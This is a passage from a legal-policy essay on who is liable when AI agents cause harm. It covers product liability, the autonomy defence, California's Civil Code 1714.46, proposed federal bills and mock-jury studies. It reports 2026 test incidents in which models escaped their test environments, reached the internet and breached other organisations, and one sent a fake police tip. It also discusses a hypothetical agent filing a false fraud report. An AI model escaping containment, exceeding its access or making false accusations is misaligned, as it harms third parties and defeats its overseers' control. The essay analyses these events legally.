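Article 13 applies only if the product was defective and the defect contributed to the damage. A deployer therefore has a strong reason to argue that its agent was safe in any foreseeable use and that the firm's conduct alone caused the harm. If a court agrees, the deployer owes nothing. The firm's conduct remains relevant, but the dispute is about whether there was a defect rather than each party's share of responsibility.

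### When one company supplies the model to another

Agents often combine a developer's model with a deployer's tools and instructions. Under the European Union's directive, the model is a *component*, a term that covers intangible items as well as any digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A model that runs on the developer's own computers can therefore be a component of the deployer's agent.

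The deployer is liable for a defective model that it builds into its agent. The developer is also liable if its model made the agent defective, and the victim can collect the whole award from either company. But the developer has a defence if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. The developer has a good argument if its model is honest in ordinary use, but the deployer connects it to pharmacy accounts and instructs it to use any pressure that works. The argument is much weaker if the model invents a cancellation request despite clear instructions to be honest.

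The two companies can still divide the final cost between themselves, as Nguyen and colleagues expect, but they can't use a contract to limit what they owe the victim. A deployer can agree in advance not to recover its costs from the developer of a defective software component if that developer is a small business. This protects start-ups from larger business customers without reducing the victim's rights.

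American law has a similar rule for components, which Conway applied to Google in *Garcia*. A component supplier is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm. The mother alleged that the model behind the characters was first built at Google and that Google provided computing services the app couldn't have worked without. Conway held that these allegations were enough for the claim to continue. She explained that the claim would have failed if the app's makers had merely used technology similar to what Google had made public.

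Most developers have a more distant relationship with deployers than the one alleged in *Garcia*. A developer that sells the same general-purpose model to thousands of companies, and has no role in connecting it to a bank's website, probably doesn't take a substantial part in designing the invoice agent. The victim would then have to prove that the model itself was defective, even though the deployer chose the tools and wrote the standing instructions. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) argues that there are important gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for developers. The most useful evidence against a developer would probably be its own records of how often the model broke rules in testing.

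## Can a defendant say that the AI acted on its own?

A company facing a claim over harm caused by an AI agent might argue that the AI acted on its own. This *autonomy defence* places responsibility on the software, which nobody can sue, rather than on the user or another company. If a court accepted it, the customer in the invoice case could prove exactly what the agent did to her and still have nobody to collect from.

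The defendant could mean that the agent's act was so unexpected that a court should not trace the harm back past it. The defendant could also mean that no human intended the act, which matters where the law requires intent.

A 2026 article in *PNAS* sorts responses to AI harm into ignorance, diminished control and condemnation. The defence that the AI acted on its own seems to combine the first two, since the company says it didn't know what the agent would do and couldn't have stopped it. In the Path Model, both excuses concern the capacity to prevent the harm.

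### When a later event ends liability

If a careless driver breaks a cyclist's leg and lightning strikes her on the way into the hospital, a court would not usually make the driver pay for the burns, even though she was there because of him. Lawyers call the lightning a *superseding cause*, a later event so far outside the risks the defendant created that he is not liable for the harm it causes. The driver would usually still be liable for a surgeon's mistake in setting the leg, because imperfect treatment is an ordinary risk of being injured.

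An agent's misbehaviour is generally more like the surgeon's mistake. If the deployer was careless to give a debt-collection agent access to a bank's fraud page, that is because the agent might misuse the page, so the deployer can't then claim the misuse was unforeseeable. It doesn't matter that nobody predicted this particular report, as long as the kind of harm was foreseeable.

The agent's apparent freedom to choose doesn't help the deployer much. A deliberate crime by another person can sometimes break the chain of causation between a defendant's actions and the harm, partly because the victim can hold that person responsible instead. A dog also makes choices, but an owner who leaves the gate open can't escape liability by arguing that the dog chose to bite someone.

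The argument that the AI acted on its own is better for a defendant whose own conduct had little to do with the risk, such as the developer of an honest model that a deployer has told to use any pressure that works. But that developer is blaming the deployer, so the AI's autonomy doesn't help its case.

### The 2026 test incidents

In most disputes over AI agents, a company can point to the person who gave the instruction. In a series of incidents in 2026, the companies could not do this because they were testing their own models. As Stan (2026) describes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, models from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments, reached the internet and breached other organisations, although no human had told them to.

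OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the company called the incident "unprecedented". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had carried out the attack.

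Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July 30 and September 9. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company says it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

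The models acted on their own only in the sense that nobody ordered them to break into those particular companies. Somebody set the task, built the test environment and decided how to separate it from the internet. The company testing the model was also its developer, deployer and user, so it wrote every layer of the specification.

Anthropic's incidents show why that matters. Suppose a film company tells a contractor that he may smash the windows of a house because it is an empty film set, but sends him to the wrong address. The family inside would expect the company to pay. If the contractor saw them eating dinner and carried on, he would have less of an excuse, but the company would still have made a mistake. The misconfiguration was a similar mistake, made before the models did anything wrong, and a victim could argue that it was negligent whatever a court thought about the models.

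The disclosures also weaken the defence for other developers. OpenAI might have argued in July that nobody had seen such an attack before, but a developer that runs a similar test now will find it much harder to argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

### When the law requires intent

The lack of a human order causes more trouble in criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences don't require intent to cause damage, but the access must still be intentional. Victims can also sue under the act, but only for conduct that violates it.

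A user who orders an agent to hack a bank clearly has the necessary intent, but a user who only asks the agent to get money may not. Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. That could apply to a user who suspected what the agent would do and chose not to find out, but it would not cover one who was genuinely surprised. A company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it, so if none of OpenAI's staff meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, it is hard to say that OpenAI did.

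Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". At a Senate hearing on September 30, Paul Ohm of Georgetown University made a similar point about hacking without human intent, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

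Weil's warning fits crimes and civil claims that depend on intent better than negligence. If an escaped agent damaged a company's systems, the company could still sue the developer for careless testing. But if the developer had tested the agent carefully, the company might have no claim against anyone, and Weil's warning would hold for negligence too.

The same gap could affect the customer in the invoice case. Many American states protect people who report a suspected crime in good faith, and a person who is falsely accused must usually show that the reporter knew the report was false or was reckless about it. If a court gave similar protection to a report sent to a bank, the customer would have to show who had that state of mind. The firm's owner didn't know about the report, and the deployer had never heard of the customer. The agent had the ledger, which showed that she owed nothing,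 but software may not count as knowing anything.

Her situation is plausible. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing.

### Judging the conduct instead of the mind

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin accept that AI programs have no intentions in the legal sense. They therefore propose judging what the programs do by objective standards and holding the people and companies behind them responsible.

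Negligence law already judges people by their conduct, without looking into their minds. Courts can also presume that someone intended the natural results of an act. Ayres and Balkin would apply such standards to AI, and they argue that using an AI in place of a human should not reduce the care a person owes.

In the invoice case, a court following this approach would ask what a reasonable person with the agent's information would have known. Anyone who had read the ledger would have known the accusation was false. The court could treat the report as knowingly false and hold the firm, the deployer or both liable, as it would if an employee had lied to the bank.

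This works less well for crimes. Employers often have to pay for harms they didn't intend. Sending an engineer to prison for an intention that a court has attributed to a program is much harder to justify, because punishment is supposed to reflect the guilt of the person punished.

It is also unclear which objective standard would apply when an agent can do things that people can't. An agent that reads a million records in an hour might notice a danger that no human employee would have spotted. If the standard is what a reasonable human would notice, the company escapes liability for a harm its agent could have foreseen. A standard based on what a good agent would notice avoids that result, but courts would need evidence about how comparable agents behave. Neither standard determines how the firm and the deployer should share the cost.

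### What negligence can and cannot reach

A company can be liable for negligence if it skipped tests, ignored bad results, gave an agent permissions it didn't need or kept running the agent after a similar accident, but not if it did everything a careful company would have done. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

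Suppose a deployer's agents carry out a billion tasks a year. Even with every sensible precaution, one task in ten million goes wrong and costs an outsider $100,000. That makes 100 victims and $10 million in losses a year. The only remaining safeguard would cost $20 million a year and prevent half of the accidents, saving $5 million. A court would probably find that a reasonable company could do without it, so the deployer wouldn't be negligent and the victims would bear the whole $10 million.

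Under strict liability, the deployer would pay the $10 million, which it could recover by charging an extra cent per task. It still wouldn't buy the safeguard, because paying the victims is cheaper. In the short run, then, the same number of people get hurt under either rule, and the rules differ in who pays.

Over time, strict liability might also make the agents safer. A deployer that pays for every accident gains from finding a cheaper safeguard, even one that no victim's lawyer would think to suggest. It also has a reason to stop offering tasks that earn less than the cost of the harm they cause. Under negligence, a company that already meets the standard of care gains little from doing either.

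Lawyers have long made these arguments for strict liability about blasting with explosives, where accidents happen despite great care and the people nearby get little of the benefit. The arguments therefore don't depend on the AI acting on its own. But an agent's unpredictability strengthens the comparison with blasting, so a company that stresses how little it could control its agent may be supporting the case for holding it strictly liable.

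### What California has ruled out

California has banned the simplest version of the autonomy defence. Under section 1714.46 of its Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The ban therefore covers the firm in the invoice case as well as the deployer and the developer.

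Under the section, a defendant can still raise other defences and present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The table applies this to the deployer.

| What the deployer argues | Does the California law allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agent sent the report on its own, so we aren't liable | No |
| The bank would have frozen her account anyway | Yes, as evidence on causation |
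| No careful company would have expected a false fraud report | Yes, as evidence on foreseeability |
| The firm saw an earlier false report and did nothing | Yes, as evidence of another party's fault |
| The developer's model was badly trained | Yes, for the same reason |

The first and third arguments may rest on the same facts. Suppose the agent had sent ten million messages without ever making a false accusation. The deployer could use that record to argue that nobody could have foreseen the report, though not that the agent alone was responsible. A jury that accepts that argument will probably clear the deployer, so arguing that the report was unforeseeable can achieve much of what the autonomy defence was meant to achieve.

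The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that, under the bill, courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, quotes both groups. The California Legislature's later analysis notes that Senate amendments of September 2, 2025 clarified the bill's effect on defences and evidence. The enacted text protects all three kinds of evidence.

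The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls the ban narrow. The ban closed off an argument that no defendant had won with, as far as the Senate committee knew. The committee's one example of an attempt was Air Canada's argument about its chatbot. The airline lost and had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Supporters wanted to settle the point before companies spent decades testing it in court.

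The California law gives little help to a victim whose claim requires intent. The victim must prove that intent, so a company can argue that nobody intended the harm without raising a defence. The Senate committee's analysis confirms that victims must still prove every element of their claims.

Comparative fault may matter more in practice. A deployer that can't blame the agent has more reason to blame the firm's instructions, and the California law lets it do so. Nguyen and colleagues found that some mock jurors moved the AI's share of the fault to the user or the victim without any lawyer encouraging them.

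### Two proposals in Congress

Federal officials have mostly preferred existing law to new rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think liability under current law would work better. Legal experts told Eastland that current law may be too weak, and that few precedents show who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful developers have to be.

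Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to change the hacking law. They announced their AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

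According to 葉, the bill would apply to operators who know that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

For developers, this would replace the search for intent with a test close to negligence. It would usually be clear what the developer knew, because leading developers test their models' hacking skills and publish the results. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, and a careful developer would still owe nothing. The bill also wouldn't help the customer in the invoice case, because the agent lied about her but didn't hack anyone.

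Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went further on October 7, 2026, when she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to another release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc adds that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

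That would close the gap that negligence leaves and make the autonomy defence pointless for developers. In the earlier example, somebody would owe the 100 victims the $10 million. But the draft is aimed at developers, and the mistake in the invoice case may well have been the deployer's decision to give the agent access to the bank's fraud page. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

Hawley's earlier attempt to widen liability, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would have classified AI systems as products and made developers liable for failing to take reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that it and another Hawley bill would set back American AI and the economy. A liability rule could keep useful agents off the market, especially if only large companies could afford the insurance. But an agent that is profitable only because other people bear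 the losses from its accidents may not be worth having.

A more specific objection to strict liability for developers is that they often can't control what happens after a sale. The problem is greatest with open-weight models, which users can download, alter and run on their own computers. The developer can't monitor such a model or switch it off, and may earn nothing from the use that caused the harm. If developers had to pay for every accident, however careful they had been, they might stop releasing models this way, and a deployer that removed the safeguards would have less reason to be careful. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by letting developers recover the cost from a careless deployer, though that would help only when the deployer had money.

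The Hawley-Murphy bill also has a criminal part, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to prison if their companies' products cause damage. Criminal law usually reserves prison for people who knew what they were doing or consciously took a serious risk, and a developer who merely "should have known" did neither. Civil liability for failing to provide reasonable safeguards would compensate victims without extending criminal guilt to such developers.

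## Where do ordinary judgments and the law part, and should the law follow them?

Ordinary people and the law differ most clearly on whether an AI can carry some of the blame and whether a party must be at fault before it has to pay. The table compares the experiments' results with product liability law and with agency law as it would apply if the AI agent were a human legal agent. The ratings come from Carro and Lagnado.

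| | Experiments | Agency law | Product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the AI bear blame? | Yes, for many people, though usually less than a human | No, it isn't a legal person | No, it is the product |
| How far does a user who set only a goal answer for the harm? | Partly, with average blame of 28 to 50 out of 100 | In full, if the agent counts as the user's employee | Not at all, unless the user also counts as a maker |
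| How much should the developer foresee? | A lot (rated 81 if it ignored its tests, 62 if it tested too little) | Little, unless it is itself a principal | Any misuse that a maker should expect |
| Do blame and payment go together? | Largely | No, careful employers pay for careless employees | Not under strict liability, though American design claims resemble negligence |
| Can the victim's share rise when the AI's share disappears? | Yes, some mock jurors raise it | No, the employer takes an employee's whole share | Only for the victim's own carelessness |

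Ordinary judgment is harsher than some legal rules and more lenient than others. In the invoice case, the participants were more lenient toward the firm than a court would be if it treated the agent as the firm's employee, but harsher than product liability law, which concerns makers and sellers.

### Wanting to punish a machine

In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues asked 3,315 Americans to judge a legal offence in medicine or war. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human that committed the offence, either completely on its own or with a human supervisor. Participants rated the wrongdoer on scales from 0 to 3.

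| | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the offence | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of what it did | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines more than half as much as the humans, although they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done.

On average, they also didn't think punishment would deter a machine from future offences or satisfy the demand for retribution, though they did think a machine could learn from its wrongdoing. They opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay compensation, and giving them physical independence, without which a criminal sentence is hard to imagine. A smaller survey of a demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

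Lima and colleagues call this a contradiction. It is more striking because participants said what they thought punishment would achieve before they read about the offence. Those who had just said that punishing machines is pointless had a reason to answer consistently, but many still favoured punishment.

Still, the averages probably exaggerate how many individuals contradicted themselves. The punishment ratings for machines had a standard deviation of 1.28, more than the 1.12 that an even spread over the four answers would give, so many people must have chosen no punishment or the maximum. People who expected punishment to deter machines also tended to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34). This correlation is too weak to remove the contradiction, but some people who wanted punishment evidently expected it to work.

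It looks doubtful that participants said "punish" when they really wanted reform, as Lima and colleagues suggest they may have. Reform was the only purpose participants expected punishment to serve, but those who believed more strongly in reform did not want more punishment (the correlation was −0.02).

The public may also be too pessimistic about deterrence. *‘Hard AI Crime’* argues that lawmakers could design disincentives for AI agents that calculate how best to reach a goal. Such an agent would avoid an act if the penalty outweighed the gain. This would work only if someone had built the agent to count the penalty as a loss, so the approach is closer to product design than to punishment. Deleting the invoice agent after the false fraud report would be a loss to its owners, but it wouldn't return the customer's $100,000.

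### How people judged the humans and companies nearby

Lima and colleagues also asked about others whom existing law might hold liable, such as the machine's manufacturer and supervisor. Participants considered all of them responsible and deserving of punishment to a similar degree. They judged the supervisor more harshly when the machine was supervised, and everyone else more harshly when it was completely autonomous.

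A company that stresses the independence of an agent it built may help the person who was meant to watch the agent, but it seems to hurt itself. Lima and colleagues conclude that sharing liability among everyone involved would fit public opinion, and suggest joint and several liability as a starting point.

Compensation is different from punishment, however. In a later study, *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (Lima, Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, 2023), 572 people considered a range of cases drawn from 37 scenarios in which machines cause harm, and said how much the user and the developer should each pay in legal damages. They expected both to pay, and developers to pay more.

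The amounts depended partly on how morally wrong the conduct seemed. Ordinary compensation depends on the loss, and the customer lost $100,000 whether the deployer was slightly careless or outrageously so. Only punitive damages would add to that sum. People seem to use "damages" to express blame as well as to compensate for a loss.

Research by Hans, cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found little sign that jurors make companies pay just because they have money. This counts against the explanation that people expect developers to pay more simply because developers are richer. Jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. They were also more suspicious of injured people who sued, which could work against the customer.

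### Did anyone have enough control?

If a driver has her car checked regularly and a wheel still comes off, she isn't to blame for the crash, because she couldn't foresee or prevent it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias applied this principle to machines that learn, and *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (Kneer and Christen, 2024) sets out his argument. A learning machine changes over time and is hard to predict, so its designers, owners and users have only limited control over it. In some cases, none of them can fairly be blamed for what it does, and it makes little sense to blame the machine. That leaves a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which nobody is morally responsible.

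Kneer and Christen tested how people react to a case of this kind, adapted from one by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either a human or an AI that made its own decisions. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, rated moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one, but held the general more responsible when he had sent the AI. The average responsibility assigned to the general and pilot together did not detectably change. The pattern was similar in all three countries.

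So participants didn't see a gap. But they may have been unfair to the general, so their judgments can't refute Matthias's claim, which is about what is fair. A better objection, made by some scholars whom Lima and colleagues cite, is that people who release a system they can't understand or control are responsible for that choice. In the invoice case, this objection applies to the deployer, which let an unpredictable agent use a bank's fraud page.

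If releasing the agent was reasonable and everyone took proper care, the objection fails, and Matthias is probably right that nobody is to blame. But someone may still have to pay under vicarious or strict liability, so a responsibility gap leaves the victim without compensation only where the law makes compensation depend on fault.

Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center want to assign responsibility for AI in roughly the way medieval English law did for animals. As Farrar explains, their scheme compares a low-risk system with a clear owner to a Pomeranian, and a dangerous system with an owner, which needs closer regulation, to a pit bull. It compares freely copied models that no single organisation maintains to foxes, and dangerous agents outside anyone's control to wolves. Victims of the last group may find nobody to hold accountable. The invoice agent has two owners in this scheme,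 because the firm and the deployer both have some control over it, so the difficulty is deciding between them.

### The wish to punish somebody

John Danaher adds a psychological claim to Matthias's argument. When something causes harm, people want to find and punish a culprit. If nobody deserves punishment, there is a *retribution gap* between the punishment people want and what anyone can justly impose. Kneer and Christen warn that people might punish humans who took every precaution, or blame the machine and excuse careless humans. Manufacturers could exploit this by encouraging people to blame the machine. People might also lose trust in the law if it often failed to satisfy their wish for punishment.

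There is good evidence that people want to punish machines. Lima and colleagues' participants wanted to punish machines they considered barely aware, and Kneer and Christen's participants rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the middle of the scale. *Blaming Humans and Machines* mentions a cruder example, in which people vandalised autonomous vehicles after a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian.

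It is less clear that people take their frustration out on blameless humans. The general's higher rating fits that idea, but participants may have thought that sending an AI to war was reckless. In Feier and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people who lost a bonus were slightly more lenient towards those who had failed after relying on a machine, whereas we would expect harsher treatment if people needed a human to punish.

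The evidence that people excuse careless humans is also weak. Kneer and Christen write that people partly excuse commanders who work with an autonomous system, but the ratings in their study show the reverse. Earlier studies likewise found that managers, companies and developers kept most of their blame when participants could also blame the machine.

In a direct test, researchers would tell participants that every human and company had taken proper care, then ask whether they still wanted to punish one of them. Researchers could also check whether punishing the company reduces the wish to punish the AI, a question Lima and colleagues leave open. None of these experiments measured trust in the law.

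### The nearest human

In 2009, a faulty device on Air France Flight 447 caused the autopilot to disconnect. The pilots then made a series of errors, and all 228 people on board died. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automation, observed that the public and the official report mostly blamed the pilots and treated the fault as secondary. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who had little control but takes the blame. Like the front of a car, which crumples to protect the passengers, this person protects the technology and its makers.

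Elish sees the same pattern in the 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. According to MIT Technology Review, the first headlines blamed Uber, but within days the coverage had shifted to a distracted safety driver. A grand jury later indicted the driver for negligent homicide.

These are selected cases, and the people who described them often had something to protect. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, tested whether people with no stake in the matter judge the same way. Thirty Americans eligible for jury service read descriptions of 16 accidents in which an AI hands control of a car to its driver. They rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), and their average was 13. Two more groups of 30 used the same scale with the AI replaced by its developers, where the average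 was 12, or by the company that created it, where the average was 15.

The results look unfair to the drivers who had only moments to react. But no version had a human hand over the wheel, so participants may blame whoever is driving, regardless of who drove before.

Avery's next experiment used a different case to solve that problem. A judge follows a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual, and auditors later suspect racial bias. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human expert, and 130 people divided the fault between adviser and judge. The average was 47 for the human expert, close to an even split, and 38 for the AI, which put more of the fault on the judge. The judge was responsible for the final decision in both versions, so the nine-point difference is fairly good evidence that people blame the human decision-maker more when the adviser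 is a machine.

Participants also rated whether each adviser and judge had the moral capacity for the task. The AI scored 18 out of 100, the human expert 50 and the judge 63. Participants tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher. Avery thinks people hesitate to fault a machine because they don't see it as capable of acting wrongly.

The moral crumple zone doesn't fit every user of an AI agent. In Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, a man gave an agent a goal and went shopping. He was the human closest to the hacking, but participants blamed him far less than the developer. The drivers and judge in Avery's work, by contrast, had been handed control or had approved the result. Perhaps people blame a human most when that person seems to have made the last decision.

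If so, a confirmation step could change who gets blamed for the false fraud report. If the agent sends the report without showing it to the firm's owner, the owner resembles the man who went shopping, but an owner who clicked "yes" on an unclear screen is more like Avery's judge. The step could then protect both customers and the deployer, who could escape blame even if nobody could have spotted the false accusation from what the screen showed.

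### Reasons for the law to follow ordinary judgment

Juries already bring ordinary judgment into court. Carro and Lagnado cite the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré for the view that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. In a negligence case, a jury may have to decide, without a formula, whether the firm's vague request was close enough to the loss to count as its legal cause.

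People's ordinary judgments about causes depend a good deal on moral judgment. Avery describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which an administrative assistant and a professor each take one pen from a receptionist's desk, although only assistants are allowed to. No pens are left when the receptionist needs one. Participants said the professor had caused the problem and the assistant had not.

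Legal scholars disagree about whether courts can decide what caused a harm without first judging who should be responsible. According to Avery, formalists think a judge can establish the cause from the facts and only then decide who is responsible, while realists think that calling something the legal cause is just a way of saying who should be responsible. If the realists are right, the law can't keep ordinary moral judgment out of AI cases, because the legal test depends on it.

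Law also needs some public acceptance. Lima and colleagues warn that if legal responsibility drifts too far from what people understand by responsibility, the law may become unfamiliar to those it governs, and would then exist on the books but not in practice. The clustering of the jury verdicts just below the threshold for the victim's fault suggests that this can happen, since jurors can work around a rule they find unjust.

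That is a reason to avoid rules that most people would find absurd, but it doesn't justify copying every public reaction. Vicarious liability has survived even though people tend to link payment with blame. A rule that deployers pay for their agents' wrongs could presumably survive too, especially since people already expect developers to pay more than users.

### Reasons for the law to go its own way

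The main objection to the law following ordinary judgments is that they change with how a case is described. Participants blamed the user who asked only for money about 20 points less when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts instead of one, although his request was the same. If verdicts followed these reactions closely, a company could improve its legal position by choosing how its expert diagrams the product.

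Hart and Honoré's argument is also weaker for AI agents than it looks. They observed that people prefer to trace harm to a free and deliberate human act rather than to a natural event, but an AI agent's action is neither. Some participants treat the agent as a tool and others as something that chose to commit a crime, so there is not yet one settled common-sense answer for the law to follow.

Much of this variation is irrelevant to the victim. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* points out that someone hit by a car should hardly care whether a human or a computer was driving, because the injury is equally serious. The customer in the invoice case could likewise say that a false report is equally harmful whether it comes from an employee or an agent.

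Some ordinary judgments are stable. Kneer and Christen found much the same pattern in three countries, and people consistently blame developers that ignored their own tests. But a stable judgment isn't necessarily useful to a court. Even if everyone agreed that the AI deserved 30% of the blame, the customer couldn't collect 30% of her loss from it.

The law could reasonably rely on ordinary judgment to decide whether a party took enough care, as juries already do, and use a legal rule to decide who is liable for the agent's actions. Jurors are well placed to judge whether it was careless to give a debt-collection agent access to a bank's fraud page. But they have no special insight into whether the firm or the deployer should bear the agent's own share of the blame, and few will realise how much money depends on that decision.

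### What a verdict form or instruction could correct

A verdict form could include a line for the AI's conduct, as it does for a human employee's. The judge would then add the AI's share to that of the company legally responsible for the agent. Suppose a jury assigns 30% to the firm, 50% to the deployer and 20% to the AI. If the deployer is responsible for the agent, its total is 70%. If the firm is responsible, each has 50%. The customer bears none of the AI's share in either case.

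This would prevent most blame leakage, but it would probably require a change in the law. It could also encourage jurors to blame the AI more than they otherwise would. That would matter if jurors shifted blame from a careless deployer to the AI and the judge then assigned it to the firm, but not much if the judge returned the blame to the company it came from.

As a simpler remedy, the judge could tell jurors that the AI can't bear fault, and that this alone is no reason to increase the victim's share. One mock juror in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* reasoned without help: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Others moved the AI's points to the victim. The instruction would give such jurors a reason not to, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't test one like it.

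The form could also require jurors to say, before they assign percentages, whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm and whether it could have done so. Answers to such questions predicted the order of mock jurors' fault shares better than their size. The questions might therefore stop a jury from blaming a powerless user more than a careless deployer, but they wouldn't determine whether the deployer deserves 55% or 80% of the blame.

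Defining legal terms more carefully may achieve less. Avery asked 35 people about fault, blame, legal liability and several kinds of cause, and gave them short definitions of "proximate cause" and "factual cause". Participants assigned the driver nearly the same amount for each term. A sample this small could easily miss modest differences, and Carro and Lagnado's participants did distinguish causing a loss from deserving blame for it. But a judge shouldn't assume that jurors will distinguish the terms just because the instructions define them separately.

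Explaining the human's position looks more promising. People who supervise a machine can lose both skill and attention, and they find it hard to overrule its advice. Avery's final study suggests that telling people about these problems might partly correct the bias against the human. In a trial over the invoice agent, that could mean showing jurors the approval screen, how long the owner usually had to read it, and how many harmless requests had come before the false one.

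## Should a company escape liability because the user wrote a bad specification?

A company that can't blame its AI agent can still use the *bad-specification defence*, the argument that a harm is wholly or partly the user's fault because the user instructed the agent badly. In the invoice case, the deployer would say that the firm should have told the agent which debt collection methods not to use. Jurors may be receptive, since people already give some blame to a user who only set a goal.

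The defence can mean three things. The deployer may be arguing that it owes the customer nothing because the firm alone caused her loss, or that it owes her less because the firm was also at fault. Or it may accept that it has to pay her but want some of the money back from the firm.

If the firm carelessly left a sentence out of the specification, it is fair to ask the firm to contribute to the customer's compensation. But that omission may be much too weak a reason to refuse to pay the customer, because it doesn't show that the deployer was right to give a debt-collection agent access to a bank's fraud page.

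### What the defence costs the victim

Suppose a jury finds the firm 30% at fault, the deployer 50% and the developer 20%. The customer lost $100,000 and did nothing wrong, and the firm has no money. The table shows what she collects with these shares and what she would collect if the defence persuaded the jury to raise the firm's share to 60%.

| Rule | Firm 30% at fault | Firm 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
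| Several liability | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability, 51% threshold | $70,000 | $40,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Under several liability, the defence moves $30,000 from the customer to the two companies. The threshold rule doesn't help her, because neither company reaches 51% in either case. Only the firm ever reaches it, and the firm can't pay.

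Under full joint and several liability, the customer is paid in full whether or not the firm has money. If the firm is penniless, the defence is nearly pointless. The deployer pays about $71,400 and the developer about $28,600 in both cases, as long as their shares stay in the same proportion and they split the bill accordingly. If the firm has money, the companies can recover $30,000 or $60,000 from it.

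The defence therefore harms victims most when the user is poor, uninsured or hard to find. If the deployer convinces the court that the firm alone was responsible, no rule for dividing fault protects the customer. She can claim only against the firm and collects nothing.

### The case for blaming the user

The firm knows things that no deployer could easily find out, such as which customers dispute their bills and who paid in cash last week. It also chose to hand the work to software. Gabison and Xian note that an agent suitable for one task may be unsuitable for another. A firm that lets a bookkeeping assistant threaten debtors can fairly be asked to answer for that choice.

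Users can also limit the damage. Desai and Riedl mention a businessman who used AI tools to run an online shop. When the software quoted customers the wrong prices, he honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

If deployers paid for every accident, users would have less reason to write careful specifications. Careful users would also subsidise careless ones. If ten of a deployer's thousand users cause $1 million in losses a year and the deployer spreads the cost evenly, each user pays an extra $1,000, including the 990 who caused no losses.

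Companies also complain that they can't price the risk. Gabison and Xian point out that AI providers can't anticipate how users will deploy their products.

### The case against

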